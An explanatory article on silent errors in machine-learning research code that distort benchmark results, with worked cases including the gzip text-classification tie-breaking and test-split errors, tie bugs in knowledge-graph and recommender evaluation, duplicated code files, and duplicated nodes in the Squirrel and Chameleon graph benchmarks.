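# Errors in research code that silently change benchmark results: duplicated data, undocumented constants and mismatched architectures

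## What is a silent error in research code, and why does nothing break?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, each of which fixes a task, a dataset and a scoring rule. Nearly all benchmarks rely on what Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls "one simple trick": researchers split the data in two (the train/test split), let the model learn from one part (the training set), and score it on the other (the test set), which they keep out of training. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier score.

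A silent error is a fault in research code that raises no warning and yields a plausible but wrong result. Many other faults stop the program at once. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) uses the term "silent bugs" for faults that make the computation go wrong without a crash, a hang or an error message. That study covered Keras and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building models, but the idea also applies to the code that a team writes for a single paper. In *A recipe for training neural networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned that training often fails this way. Somebody would look into an accuracy of 140%, but hardly anybody looks into 86% when the right figure is 83%.

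### One experiment, from photographs to a table

A hypothetical team wants to recognise traffic signs. Its raw data are 10,000 photographs from a camera in a moving car, each labelled with the name of the sign. These data may already cause errors, because the camera photographs each sign many times as the car passes. The dataset may therefore hold twenty nearly identical pictures of one stop sign, and no library checks for this.

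Next, the preprocessing code shrinks each photograph, evens out the brightness and adds mirrored copies to give the model more to learn from. A mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, so the code has to change the label too. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* includes the mistake of forgetting to do this. The model can still do pretty well, because it can learn to recognize mirrored pictures and swap its answer.

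Then the team splits the data, say 8,000 photographs for training and 2,000 for testing. If the code assigns them at random, pictures of the same stop sign end up in both sets, and the model can get some test answers right through memorization. Such a picture is a cross-split duplicate, and it causes leakage, which is any route by which information about the test answers reaches the model or its scoring. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), following the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, defines leakage more briefly as a breach of the separation between training data and unseen data. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, mention a less obvious route, in which researchers watch the test score during training and stop when it looks good. The accepted practice is to set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, and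 watch the score on that instead.

The team now picks an architecture, the structure of the model. Most image models are neural networks, which pass a photograph through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable weights. The code handles photographs in batches and stores each batch as one block of numbers. Karpathy describes programmers who rearrange that block wrongly and so mix numbers from different photographs. The network usually still trains acceptably because it learns to ignore the other photographs.

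During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. A programmer who means to cap the size of each adjustment may cap the loss by mistake, and the model then learns nothing from the most unusual examples. A programmer can also get a sign wrong, and the code is still valid. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects mismatches between papers and their code, and in one of them the paper's formula penalises negative values of a quantity while the code penalises positive ones.

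Scoring compares the model's answers with the labels and computes a metric, such as accuracy (the share of answers that are right). A fault here can inflate a new method's scores, as it did in a 2023 paper on classifying text with the compression program gzip. In another case, from Baumgärtner and Gurevych, a confidence score was defined as the share of a model's sampled answers that were correct, but the code took the maximum instead of the average. With one right answer in ten, the code gives a confidence of 1 instead of 0.1.

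Finally, the team puts its score in a table beside the scores of the baselines, the existing methods it compares against. A reader cannot tell from the table whether the team ran the baselines itself or copied their scores from older papers, which may have split the data differently.

### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Programmers normally test code by running it on an input whose correct output they know. Software engineers call this known output a test oracle, and a new model doesn't have one. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that nobody can specify the model's output in advance, because the model learns it. The team doesn't know what score its method should get either, which is why it runs the experiment. The problem is older than machine learning, and 30% of the studies in *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of research on testing scientists' programs,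 reported it.

Partial checks exist. Before training, a model that has to choose among 40 kinds of sign should give each a probability of about 1/40, so its loss under the usual formula should be about −ln(1/40), or 3.69. A different starting value points to a fault. Karpathy also recommends training once with every input set to zero, which should give a worse score than training on the real pictures. Both checks are useful, but the team with twenty copies of a stop sign would pass them. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug in those libraries.

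Researchers then have only their own suspicion to rely on, and they apply it selectively. According to *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), people in computing readily accept an experiment that confirms a change helped, but when a result contradicts them, they go through every step to find out what went wrong.

In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) asked 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank to estimate the effect of an invented teaching programme on test scores. The data file used 99 for a missing score, as its documentation mentioned. Anyone who left the 99s in found a clear but false effect. At first, this effect was positive for half of the applicants, which fitted the earlier studies they had just read, and negative for the other half.

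Among applicants who had shown they could run the analysis, 7.8% caught the mistake when the result was the expected one. The share was about 1.4 percentage points higher when the result was a surprise, a relative rise of almost 20%. That estimate is shaky because it is at the edge of statistical significance and comes from a calculation the researchers added after seeing the data. The comparison they had registered beforehand gave a difference of about one point, which chance could easily produce. They conjecture that the pattern extends to favourable results, not just expected ones. The more solid finding may be that more than nine in ten of these applicants missed a documented trap on the first try, whether it led to an expected or a surprising result.

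Peer review is the last check, and reviewers seldom look at the code. Several leading conferences invite them to read it but don't require it. Hicsonmez and colleagues, who had overseen reviewing at recent computer-vision conferences, found that 16 of 74 submissions included any code. Those 16 received 48 reviews, of which two mentioned the code, only to thank the authors for providing it. This is a small sample from one subfield, and an older figure is somewhat better. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) cites a survey in which 18.3% of reviewers for a large 2019 conference had been able to look at code and found it useful.

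Looking at code is not enough to check it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) notes that reviewers rarely have time to rebuild the software environment, run every experiment and inspect the baselines. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, add that a reviewer who does run the code may confirm that it "works" without asking whether it does what the paper describes. Their example is word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Its code was public and widely used, but six years passed before anyone publicly documented that it followed different steps from the paper.

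### Three ways to spoil a comparison

Readers care mostly about which method wins, so the main concern is how an error changes the scores relative to each other. The reported gap between a new method and a baseline equals the true gap plus the error in the new method's score minus the error in the baseline's. The invented accuracies below (in per cent) show three ways to reach the same false conclusion.

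| Method | Correct code | New method inflated | Baseline deflated | Every method shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older baseline | 80 | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Stronger baseline | 84 | 84 | 81 | 87 |
| New method | 83 | 86 | 83 | 89 |
| New method's lead over the stronger baseline | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

With correct code the new method loses by a point. In the other columns it wins by two.

An inflated new method is the case most people imagine, and it is probably the easiest to expose, because anyone who rewrites the method correctly falls short of 86. A deflated baseline is harder to catch. The new method's 83 is right, so rerunning it confirms the paper, and the fault sits in the code for somebody else's method, where the team had little reason to look. (A team whose baseline does badly is in the same position as an applicant with an expected result.)

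The last column shows how duplicated photographs can affect the scores. Every method gains, and the one that memorises best gains most. The comparison looks fair because every method went through the same pipeline. If each had gained exactly four points, the ranking would not have changed, but later teams' scores on clean data would have looked unfairly low in comparison.

### What a silent error is not

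Scores also vary by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of correct code give different scores. Raff and Farris cite work in which the randomness of common libraries alone, on one set of hardware, could change results by 10%. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove a silent error, which affects every run. It can even make the wrong score look more reliable, because ten runs may give it a narrow margin of error.

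Wrong answer keys are also a separate problem. Human labellers make mistakes, and Raff and Farris note that researchers have found considerable labelling faults in some of the field's standard image datasets. Code that works perfectly may then mark a correct answer wrong. Duplicates are a borderline case, because the copies are in the data but cause leakage only when the split puts them in both the training and test sets.

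Deliberate misreporting differs from a silent error only in what somebody knew, and the code is poor evidence of that. If a baseline ran with unsuitable settings, the programmer may have been in a hurry, trusted the library, or wanted the baseline to lose, and the line of code would be the same in each case. Baumgärtner and Gurevych stress that paper-code discrepancies, where a paper's description differs from what its code does, often have harmless causes. One person may have written the paper and another the code, the authors may have simplified the text for readability, or somebody may have updated the code later. The public code may not even be the code that produced the table. Hicsonmez and colleagues think that some authors of irreproducible papers are probably frauds and that others were careless or made honest mistakes. They want authors to submit experiment logs partly because a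 forged log would be much harder to pass off as a mistake.

### Two meanings of a mismatched architecture

"Mismatched architecture" can mean two different faults. In the first, the structure of the model does not suit the data. Suppose a team classifying traffic signs chooses a network that, by construction, gives the same output for a picture and its mirror image, so it cannot tell "turn left" from "turn right". If those two signs make up a tenth of the test set in equal numbers, the network can get at most half of them right, but it could still reach 95% overall, which looks good. Searching for bugs won't reveal the problem, because the code does what the team intended. The mistake is in the choice of network and in whatever the team concludes from the score.

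In another kind of silent error, the code runs a different model from the one the paper describes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych record a case in which a paper described a three-layer graph neural network, a model for data made up of linked points. By default, the code also applied batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, after the first two layers, but the paper did not mention this. The reported score may well be right for the network that ran, but a reader who builds the network from the paper gets a different one and cannot know whether a gap in the scores comes from the missing operation or from their own mistake.

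## What went wrong in the gzip text classification paper?

Gzip is a program that compresses files. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, reported that it could also sort texts by topic, and that on five datasets it outperformed BERT, a language model with over 100 million adjustable weights that had already been trained on billions of words. The claim drew attention, and within a few days more than 1,500 people had starred the code on GitHub, a site for sharing programs, as Opitz noted in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023).

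Two unrelated errors inflated the scores. One was in the team's own scoring code, and the other was in a short script that someone else had written to load one of the five datasets. Both errors affected the scores on that dataset.

### Compressed length as a distance

Gzip shortens a text by replacing any passage that has already appeared with a short pointer back to it. If a program joins two texts and compresses the result, the second text adds fewer bytes when it repeats parts of the first. Zhiying Jiang, the paper's first author, gives an example in a later blog post, *gzip+kNN*. One sentence about a tiny flying robot and another about a sports medal each compress to 72 bytes. When Jiang joins each to a third sentence, about a flying microrobot, the pair with the robot sentence compresses to 122 bytes and the pair with the medal sentence to 130.

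The paper turns this into a number, the normalised compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (J − S) / L

Here J is the compressed length of x and y joined together, and S and L are the smaller and larger of the compressed lengths of x and y. The top of the fraction is the number of extra bytes the joined text needs beyond S, and dividing by L adjusts for length. If the microrobot sentence compressed to 80 bytes (an invented figure), its distance from the other robot sentence would be (122 − 72)/80, or 0.625, and its distance from the medal sentence would be (130 − 72)/80, or 0.725. The distance between a text and an exact copy of it is close to 0, because gzip needs only a few bytes to point back to the first copy.

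The program is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. To label a new text, it measures the text's distance from every text in the training set, finds the k closest, and picks their most common label. It has no training phase and runs on an ordinary processor, but it is slow. Jiang and colleagues needed about six days to compute the distances for their largest dataset.

The paper reported that, on six of seven English datasets, gzip was competitive with neural networks that had not been pretrained on other text. Five more datasets were unlike the text BERT was trained on: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, Filipino tweets about dengue fever, and Chinese news spelled out in the Latin alphabet. On these, gzip beat every other method. It also won by wide margins in five-shot tests, which give each method only five labelled examples per class.

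### When the two neighbours disagree

Jiang and colleagues set k to 2 throughout. Jiang's blog post explains this by a rule of thumb that k should be about the square root of the number of training examples, and the square root of 5 is roughly 2. (Five-shot means five examples per class, so a dataset with five classes has 25 examples and the rule would give k = 5.)

Two neighbours either agree or tie with one vote each. A real classifier has to break ties without knowing the correct answer, for example by trusting the closer neighbour or tossing a coin. The team's code instead looked up the correct label and marked the text right if either neighbour had it. If one of an article's neighbours was about politics and the other about sport, the method got a point whether the article was about politics or sport. This is leakage, because the method couldn't be used this way on new texts, whose correct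 labels are unknown.

The fourteen-line program printed in the paper, however, chooses between tied labels without looking at the correct answer. A reader who typed it in would have a legitimate classifier but would probably wonder why it scored lower than the published results.

Opitz worked out what the method would score if it broke ties at random. Take M test texts. In R of them both neighbours have the right label, and in T of them exactly one does. The team's optimistic score is O = (R + T)/M. A pessimistic scorer who counts every tie as wrong gets P = R/M. A coin toss gets half of the ties right, so the expected accuracy is

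E = (R + T/2)/M = ½ × ((R + T)/M + R/M) = (O + P)/2

With 1,000 texts, 700 clear successes and 200 ties of this kind, the optimistic score is 90%, the pessimistic score is 70%, and the fair score is their average, 80%. The average is fair because k is 2. With more neighbours, three labels can tie. A random pick among them is right only one time in three, so the average would be too high.

The table gives accuracies from Opitz's note, which took BERT's scores from the original paper.

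| Dataset | gzip, ties counted as right | gzip, ties broken at random | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| KirundiNews | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.879 |
| SwahiliNews | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Mean of seven datasets | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.881 |

On all three African-language datasets, gzip goes from beating BERT to losing to it. The mean covers these three and four of the English datasets, but not the Filipino tweets. Since O − E equals T/(2M), the drop is always half the share of texts that ended in a tie containing the right label. A nine-point drop in the mean therefore implies that about 18% of the test texts ended that way. On KirundiNews, nearly 20% did, or about 180 of the 923 test articles.

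The English results also got worse. Jiang and colleagues compared gzip with the average of their baselines, and on all four English datasets that Opitz reran, its published score was above that average but its corrected score is below it. The gap is less than a point on two of them, both collections of Reuters news stories. Gzip may still be about average on those two, because the baseline average includes two other nearest-neighbour methods that benefited from the same lenient scoring.

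Opitz also tried k = 1, which amounts to k = 2 with the closer neighbour deciding every tie. Gzip's mean was then 0.754, better than when a coin toss broke ties but still far behind BERT. A simple classifier that Opitz trained on word counts averaged 0.878, nearly as high as BERT. On KirundiNews it scored 0.899, higher than BERT and close to gzip's inflated score. Jiang and colleagues had included a similar classifier among their English baselines but did not report results for it on the other five datasets.

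### A test set that was the training set

The Filipino dataset, DengueFilipino, has 4,015 tweets for training and 500 for testing. Jiang and colleagues downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and short scripts for loading them. The script for this dataset loaded the training file in place of the test set. This raised no error, because the training file has the same columns and a valid label for every tweet. Hugging Face's old record of the dataset lists 4,015 examples and 428,553 bytes for both the training set and the test set. The paper's table of datasets gives the documented size of the test set, about 500, but nobody on the team seems to have compared that figure with what the code had loaded.

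The scores give the error away. With k = 1, Opitz found that gzip got 0.999 on DengueFilipino, while on no other dataset did it do better than 0.915. Each test tweet was also in the training set, so its nearest neighbour was itself and had the right label. The few failures may be identical tweets with different labels. (Jiang and colleagues had picked one label at random for any tweet that had several.)

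With k = 2, the copy provides one correct vote, but the other neighbour is a different tweet. If ties are broken at random, gzip scores 0.851, which by the formula above means that the second neighbour had a wrong label about 29% of the time. The lenient rule counted all of those ties as right because one of the two labels was correct, which produced the published score of 0.998.

Every other method in the paper was also trained on the tweets it was tested on, and most did very well. The three nearest-neighbour methods, which look up stored examples, scored highest, at 0.998, 0.993 and 0.992, and BERT scored 0.979. Jiang reports that gzip does badly on the corrected dataset.

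### How readers found the errors

Ken Schutte questioned the scoring in a blog post titled "Bad numbers in the 'gzip beats BERT' paper?". According to *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blogger's summary that borrows the paper's title, Schutte first noticed the strange choice of k = 2. An even k can produce ties, so Schutte wondered how the code handled them. Schutte read the scoring code in the team's public repository, found the rule for ties, and rescored the method. In a second post, Schutte reran more of the experiments. Three of Opitz's scores differ slightly from the published ones even under the lenient rule, and they agree with Schutte's. On Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts, the published score is 0.521 and Opitz got 0.484. Neither of the two known errors explains that gap.

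A reader reported on the paper's GitHub page that the split in the Filipino data looked wrong. A Hugging Face user, selfhwa, passed the report on to the dataset's maintainers in *Test data split maybe wrong?*. Another user, sabilmakbar, traced the fault to line 77 of the loading script and wrote the correction in *Fix the file pointer in Dataset Loading for Test Split*. A member of Hugging Face's staff confirmed the bug and updated the size of the test set from 4,015 to 500. The current version of Hugging Face's *dengue filipino* opens the test file for the test split. A Filipino hate speech dataset had the same problem, and chenxicam proposed a one-line fix in *fix wrong file for test set*. The two scripts contain nearly identical lines, so a programmer may well have copied one from the other.

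These readers could find both errors because the team had released its code. The paper's text would have been a poor guide. An appendix says the team reported the "maximum possible accuracy" for each nearest-neighbour method, but it doesn't mention ties or say that the code uses the correct label.

### The author's reply

In the blog post, published five months after the criticism began, Jiang denied that the scoring code had a bug. The team had chosen the rule deliberately, stated it in the appendix, and applied it to the other two nearest-neighbour methods, which used word2vec and a variant of BERT to measure distance. Jiang describes the result as an upper bound, the accuracy the classifier would reach if it guessed every tie correctly.

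The team chose the rule to avoid extra computation. Random guesses make scores unstable, especially in five-shot tests, where the choice of training examples already adds noise. The team had run 85 few-shot experiments, and repeating each one five times would have meant 425 runs. But this doesn't really justify the rule, because Opitz's formula gives the exact average over all possible random guesses without any repeats, and the team could have computed it from results it already had.

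Some critics had said that the code computed top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is anywhere among a model's k best guesses. Jiang replies that this is a misunderstanding. If k is 3, the neighbours' labels are tech, tech and sports, and the right answer is sports, the team's code marks the prediction wrong because tech has more votes. Under top-3 accuracy, a model like BERT, which ranks every class, would always be right if there were only three classes. Jiang is correct about the definition, but the distinction makes little difference to the paper's results. As Jiang acknowledges, when k is 2 the code gives the same number as counting a text right if either neighbour has the correct label, and every nearest-neighbour result in the paper used k = 2.

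Jiang conceded that it was unfair to compare an upper bound for gzip with ordinary accuracy for other methods, and that leaving out the random and worst-case results was a mistake. Jiang added that people apply the word "unfair" selectively, since few of them object when BERT, which was pretrained on billions of words, competes against gzip. The neural baselines also benefited from leakage. The team reported in the paper's appendix that it had tuned the baselines' settings on the test set, and acknowledged that this can only overstate their accuracy.

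Jiang says that with random tie-breaking and full training sets, gzip comes first only on SogouNews, the Chinese dataset. It is competitive on Kinyarwanda and Swahili but does badly on the other two, so the claim that it beats BERT on all five datasets no longer holds. The five-shot claim holds up better because, by Jiang's count, gzip still beats every other method on four of the five datasets. On Swahili it loses to a multilingual version of BERT pretrained on some Swahili.

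Opitz's results are less favourable to gzip than Jiang's. On KirundiNews with five examples per class, gzip averages 0.277 with ties broken at random, against 0.386 for BERT. Both figures come from five random draws of training texts, which may explain some of the disagreement with Jiang. Opitz's word-count classifier got 0.596 on the same test, so gzip's remaining lead in five-shot tests depends on which baselines are included. Jiang now calls the combination of gzip and nearest neighbours "overhyped", though not the theory behind it, and recommends it mainly when labelled examples are few or the data compress well.

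### The same error in ranking tasks

Researchers had met a similar problem a few years earlier. A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To test a model, researchers hide one entity in a true triplet, such as Paris, have the model score every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and see how high the right one ranks. In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) noticed that some new neural networks made large gains on one benchmark and none on another. For example, CapsE beat an older model, ConvE, by 60.9% on FB15k-237 but lost to it by 3.4% on WN18RR.

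For one question, the model ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers the same score as the right one. Averaged over FB15k-237, ConvKB had 125 such ties per question and CapsE had 197, while ConvE had almost none. Sun and colleagues traced the ties to a common operation inside the networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. It zeroed about 41% of the values in ConvE but 92.2% in CapsE, leaving many different triplets nearly indistinguishable in CapsE.

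Ties inflated the scores because the evaluation code always broke them in favor of the right answer. It put the right answer at the start of the list and then sorted the list by score, and many sorting routines leave equal items in their original order. *MLMLM* (2020), a paper on another method for the task, points out that a model that gave every entity a score of 0 would have perfect results.

Sun and colleagues rescored the models with the right answer placed first, last, and in a random position. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. A right answer ranked first scores 1, and one ranked fourth scores 0.25.

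| Model | Published | Right answer first | Random position | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Both newer models dropped from well above ConvE to well below it. A third, KBAT, fell from 0.518 to 0.157, but because its code leaked test triplets into training. Once Sun and colleagues had fixed the leak, the position of the right answer made no difference to KBAT's score. They also ran the random version five times and got almost identical scores, so instability is a weak objection to random tie-breaking when the test set is large.

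*MLMLM* adopted their random rule. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) proposed a "realistic" rank between the best and worst possible positions, which puts a model with constant scores in the middle of the list. This resembles Opitz's average, but averaging ranks does not always give the exact expected reciprocal rank. If two answers tie for first place, their average rank is 1.5, which has a reciprocal of 0.67, while the expected reciprocal rank is the average of 1 and ½, or 0.75.

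The error was still turning up in 2026, in recommender systems, which suggest things like products or films. Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, examined recent methods for recommending items to groups of people and found that several had code that derived from, or closely resembled, that of an earlier method, ConsRec. ConsRec's code passed every score through a function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The function should keep scores in order, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits, and at 32-bit precision raw scores of 18 and 25 both come out as exactly 1. The code also listed the right item first, so it won any ties. For a method called AlignGroup, the right item ranked first in 78.9% of tests when it won its ties and in 0.3% when it lost them, with no change to the model or its scores. Ma and Cheng also calculated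 the exact average over random orderings, and by that measure many of the published improvements shrank a great deal and the ranking of the methods changed.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, measured the effect for a deliberately crude recommender that counts how many attributes a product shares with a customer's past purchases. They tested it on 30,000 lists, each with one right product and 30 wrong ones. A standard ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.85 when the right product was placed first in each list before sorting, and 0.17 when tied products were ordered without regard to their place in the list. Guessing would score about 0.15, so the recommender was barely better than chance. They did not estimate how many published benchmarks have this fault, and methods with finely graded scores may seldom produce ties. As a quick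 check, they suggest shuffling each list before sorting it to see whether the ranking changes.

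## How does duplicated data raise a score?

In the Filipino dataset that the gzip paper used, every test tweet was also in the training set. Duplication usually affects only part of a test set, and the score is then a weighted average:

observed accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on unseen items + d × accuracy on duplicated items

If a share d of the test items have copies in the training set, these duplicates add d × (accuracy on duplicated items − accuracy on unseen items) to the score the model would get on unseen items alone. If the model is no more accurate on the duplicated items, they don't raise its score, however many there are.

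Duplicates can also reverse a ranking, and the formula gives the share of duplicates needed to do so. Suppose the traffic-sign team tests two networks on its 2,000 test photographs, 600 of which have a near-copy in the training set. The accuracies below are invented.

| Network | 1,400 unseen photographs | 600 duplicated photographs | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 82% | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 82 = 80.6% |
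| Large | 76% | 98% | 0.7 × 76 + 0.3 × 98 = 82.6% |

The large network scores two points higher overall, although it scores four points lower on signs that are not in the training set. The two scores are equal when 80 + 2d = 76 + 22d, where d is the share of test photographs with copies in the training set. This gives d = 0.2, so the small network would score higher if fewer than a fifth of the test photographs had copies.

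Copies of training examples can get into a test set when somebody builds the test set out of the training data, when a collection contains slightly altered copies of the same item, or when a programmer generates artificial examples before splitting the data. Items can also repeat within the test set, which distorts the score even if none of them appear in the training data.

### A test set taken from the training data

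In the SARCOS benchmark, a model predicts the turning force at a joint of a robot arm from the position, velocity and acceleration of all seven joints. The data scientist Rajiv Shah describes trying to reproduce published results on it in *Running Code and Failing Models* (2021), a blog post for DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software. Shah had held back part of the training data as a check, and the scores on that part and on the official test set were so far apart that Shah compared the files. Of the 4,449 test examples, 4,445 were also in the training set.

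With d at 99.9%, the observed score almost entirely measures performance on memorised data. Shah reports a mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes, so lower is better) of 2.38 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.038 for a deep neural network. Shah concludes that the network had memorised the answers, which is probably right. But a better network would also have a lower error, so the mismatch with the held-back data is stronger evidence of memorisation.

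According to a DataRobot post, more than a hundred articles relied on the SARCOS dataset. The post also advertises the company's software for catching such errors, though comparing the training and test files would be enough. The dataset-sharing site OpenML now offers only the training part of SARCOS because of the leak, so users have to make their own split.

### Finding copies that are not identical

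A search for identical rows or files misses edited copies. This matters a lot for models that work on program code, because programmers often copy a file from another project and change a few names or comments. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for such copies in ten collections of code that researchers had used to train and test models. The makers of all ten had already taken steps to remove exact copies.

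Allamanis's program ignores layout and comments. It pulls out a file's tokens, meaning the names in the code (of variables and functions, for example) and fixed values such as numbers and pieces of text. It then compares two files by their Jaccard similarity:

J = number of tokens in both files / number of tokens in either file

The program computes the Jaccard similarity between two files twice, once on their distinct tokens and once counting repeats. It treats the files as duplicates if the first value is above 0.8 and the second is above 0.7.

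Those thresholds determine which copies the program catches. If somebody copies a file with 30 different names and changes three of them, the two files share 27 names out of 33, so J is 0.82 and the program flags the pair. If they change four, the files share 26 out of 34, J is 0.76, and the program treats the copy as a new file. A model that had memorised the original would do well on either copy. A lower threshold would catch the second pair, but a low enough threshold would also match unrelated files that use the same library.

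Allamanis found that the exact thresholds had fairly little effect on the results, and also inspected 200 flagged pairs from two of the collections, all of which were real duplicates. This suggests that the program seldom flags pairs that aren't duplicates, but the inspection can't show how many duplicates it missed.

Comparing every pair of files gets slow as a collection grows. One of the collections had 112,000 usable files, or about six billion pairs, and the program needed five hours on a machine with 16 processor cores. Larger collections need hashing, which turns each file into a short number. An ordinary hash of the whole file finds exact copies quickly, but it misses a copy with one extra space because the number is completely different.

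MinHash can detect edited copies. It hashes every token in a file and keeps only the smallest result. Any token found in either file is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the two files get the same minimum only if the token that produces it is in both. The chance of a match is therefore exactly J, the fraction of the two files' distinct tokens that appear in both. With 100 different hash functions, the share of matching minimums is an estimate of J, and the program needs to look closely only at files that agree on several of them. For two files with a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04, so some pairs near the threshold are misclassified.

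### Scores on program code

Duplicates made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files in the ten collections, and more than 20% in six of them. These figures leave out one original from each group of copies. Concode, a collection of single Java functions, had the highest share, and its average group had about six copies.

The more copies a test file has, the more likely it is that at least one is in the training set. If 60% of the files go into the training set, a test file with one copy has a 60% chance that the copy is there. For a test file with five copies, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Allamanis estimated that nearly 78% of a Concode test set would have a copy in the training data. Splitting by project, which keeps all the code from one project on the same side, reduces this share. For a collection called Java-Large, it fell from about 24% to 8.9%.

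Allamanis then trained several models on data that still contained duplicates and scored each one twice, with and without the test files that also appeared in training. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Task and method | With copies in the test set | Without copies | Relative inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, simple neural network | 55.1 | 49.1 | 12% |
| Next token, names only, same network | 17.7 | 8.6 | 106% |
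| Names of variables, JsNice | 55.0 | 34.4 | 60% |
| Pieces of text in code, PHOG | 43.9 | 25.6 | 71% |
| Names of functions, code2vec | 51.0 | 44.7 | 14% |

The paper's headline figure, that duplicates inflated some scores by up to 100%, comes from the second row, where the score about doubled. Duplicates inflate the scores for names most because many names are rare. A model can learn from any file when a closing bracket is likely, but it can hardly guess an unusual variable name unless it has seen the file the name appears in. If about a quarter of the names in the test set were in duplicated files, the formula implies that the network got about 45% of those right, compared with 8.6% of the rest.

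Allamanis also varied the size of the network and found that scores were more inflated for larger networks, presumably because they have more room to memorise. The invented example of the two traffic-sign networks relies on this effect. Allamanis therefore advises researchers to include a crude method that only memorises among their baselines. If it does surprisingly well, the data may contain duplicates.

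CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection of functions and their documentation, removed near-duplicates with Allamanis's method and kept each project on one side of the split. The Stack, a much larger 2022 collection for training language models, includes a version with near-duplicates removed using MinHash, and reports that models trained on this version did better. Allamanis had found smaller gains for most methods after removing duplicates from the training data, although JsNice got worse, perhaps because it had fewer files to learn from.

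### Squirrel and Chameleon

Squirrel and Chameleon are benchmarks made from Wikipedia. Each is a graph of linked points, called nodes, that represent articles. A node's features record which nouns from a list its article contains, and the task is to predict which of five bands the article's monthly traffic falls into. Token overlap would have been a poor way to find the duplicates in these benchmarks.

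Researchers used these graphs to study heterophily, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. They widely believed that ordinary graph neural networks, which update each node using information from its neighbours, do badly on such graphs, and they had proposed many specialised networks that seemed to do better.

Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, noticed that many nodes had exactly the same traffic and neighbours. In Squirrel, 48 nodes had a monthly traffic of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Chameleon had a group of 92 such matching nodes. Different articles may well share neighbours, but traffic is a whole number anywhere up to about 850,000, so this many exact matches can't be chance. The copies often had different features, so comparing their words could miss them.

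These nodes had only outgoing links. Nearly every group also had one matching node with incoming links, which the researchers took to be the real article. They deleted every node without incoming links that matched another node in traffic and outgoing links. Squirrel shrank from 5,201 nodes to 2,223, and Chameleon from 2,277 to 890, so more than half of each benchmark had been duplicates.

The researchers measured the accuracy of GraphSAGE, one of the ordinary networks, separately on duplicates and on the other nodes. On Squirrel it was 51.7% on duplicates and 34.7% on the others, and on Chameleon it was 74.9% and 46.2%. For Squirrel, the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 44%, but GraphSAGE's accuracy in the paper's main comparison is 35.8%, so the two experiments probably used different versions or settings of the network.

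The main comparison covered 17 models. The table shows the accuracy of four of them in per cent, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN (specialised) | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) | 77.9 (1) | 40.6 (4) |
| GloGNN (specialised) | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) | 70.0 (3) | 25.9 (17) |
| FAGCN (specialised) | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) | 64.2 (5) | 41.9 (1) |
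| GCN (ordinary) | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) | 50.2 (10) | 40.9 (3) |

A simple network that the researchers had built as a baseline came second on both original graphs. It received each node's list of neighbours as part of its input, so it could recognise a duplicate by matching the lists. After filtering, it came fourth on Squirrel and twelfth on Chameleon.

A smaller training set might explain some of the drops in accuracy, but on Squirrel GCN's accuracy hardly changed and several other models improved slightly, so the leak is the better explanation there. The new rankings are less reliable than the drops, because scores on the filtered Chameleon varied by two to five points between splits and less than two points separate the first model from the fourth.

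Platonov and colleagues then built five new benchmarks, on which ordinary networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places. They concluded that much of the recent progress on heterophily was illusory.

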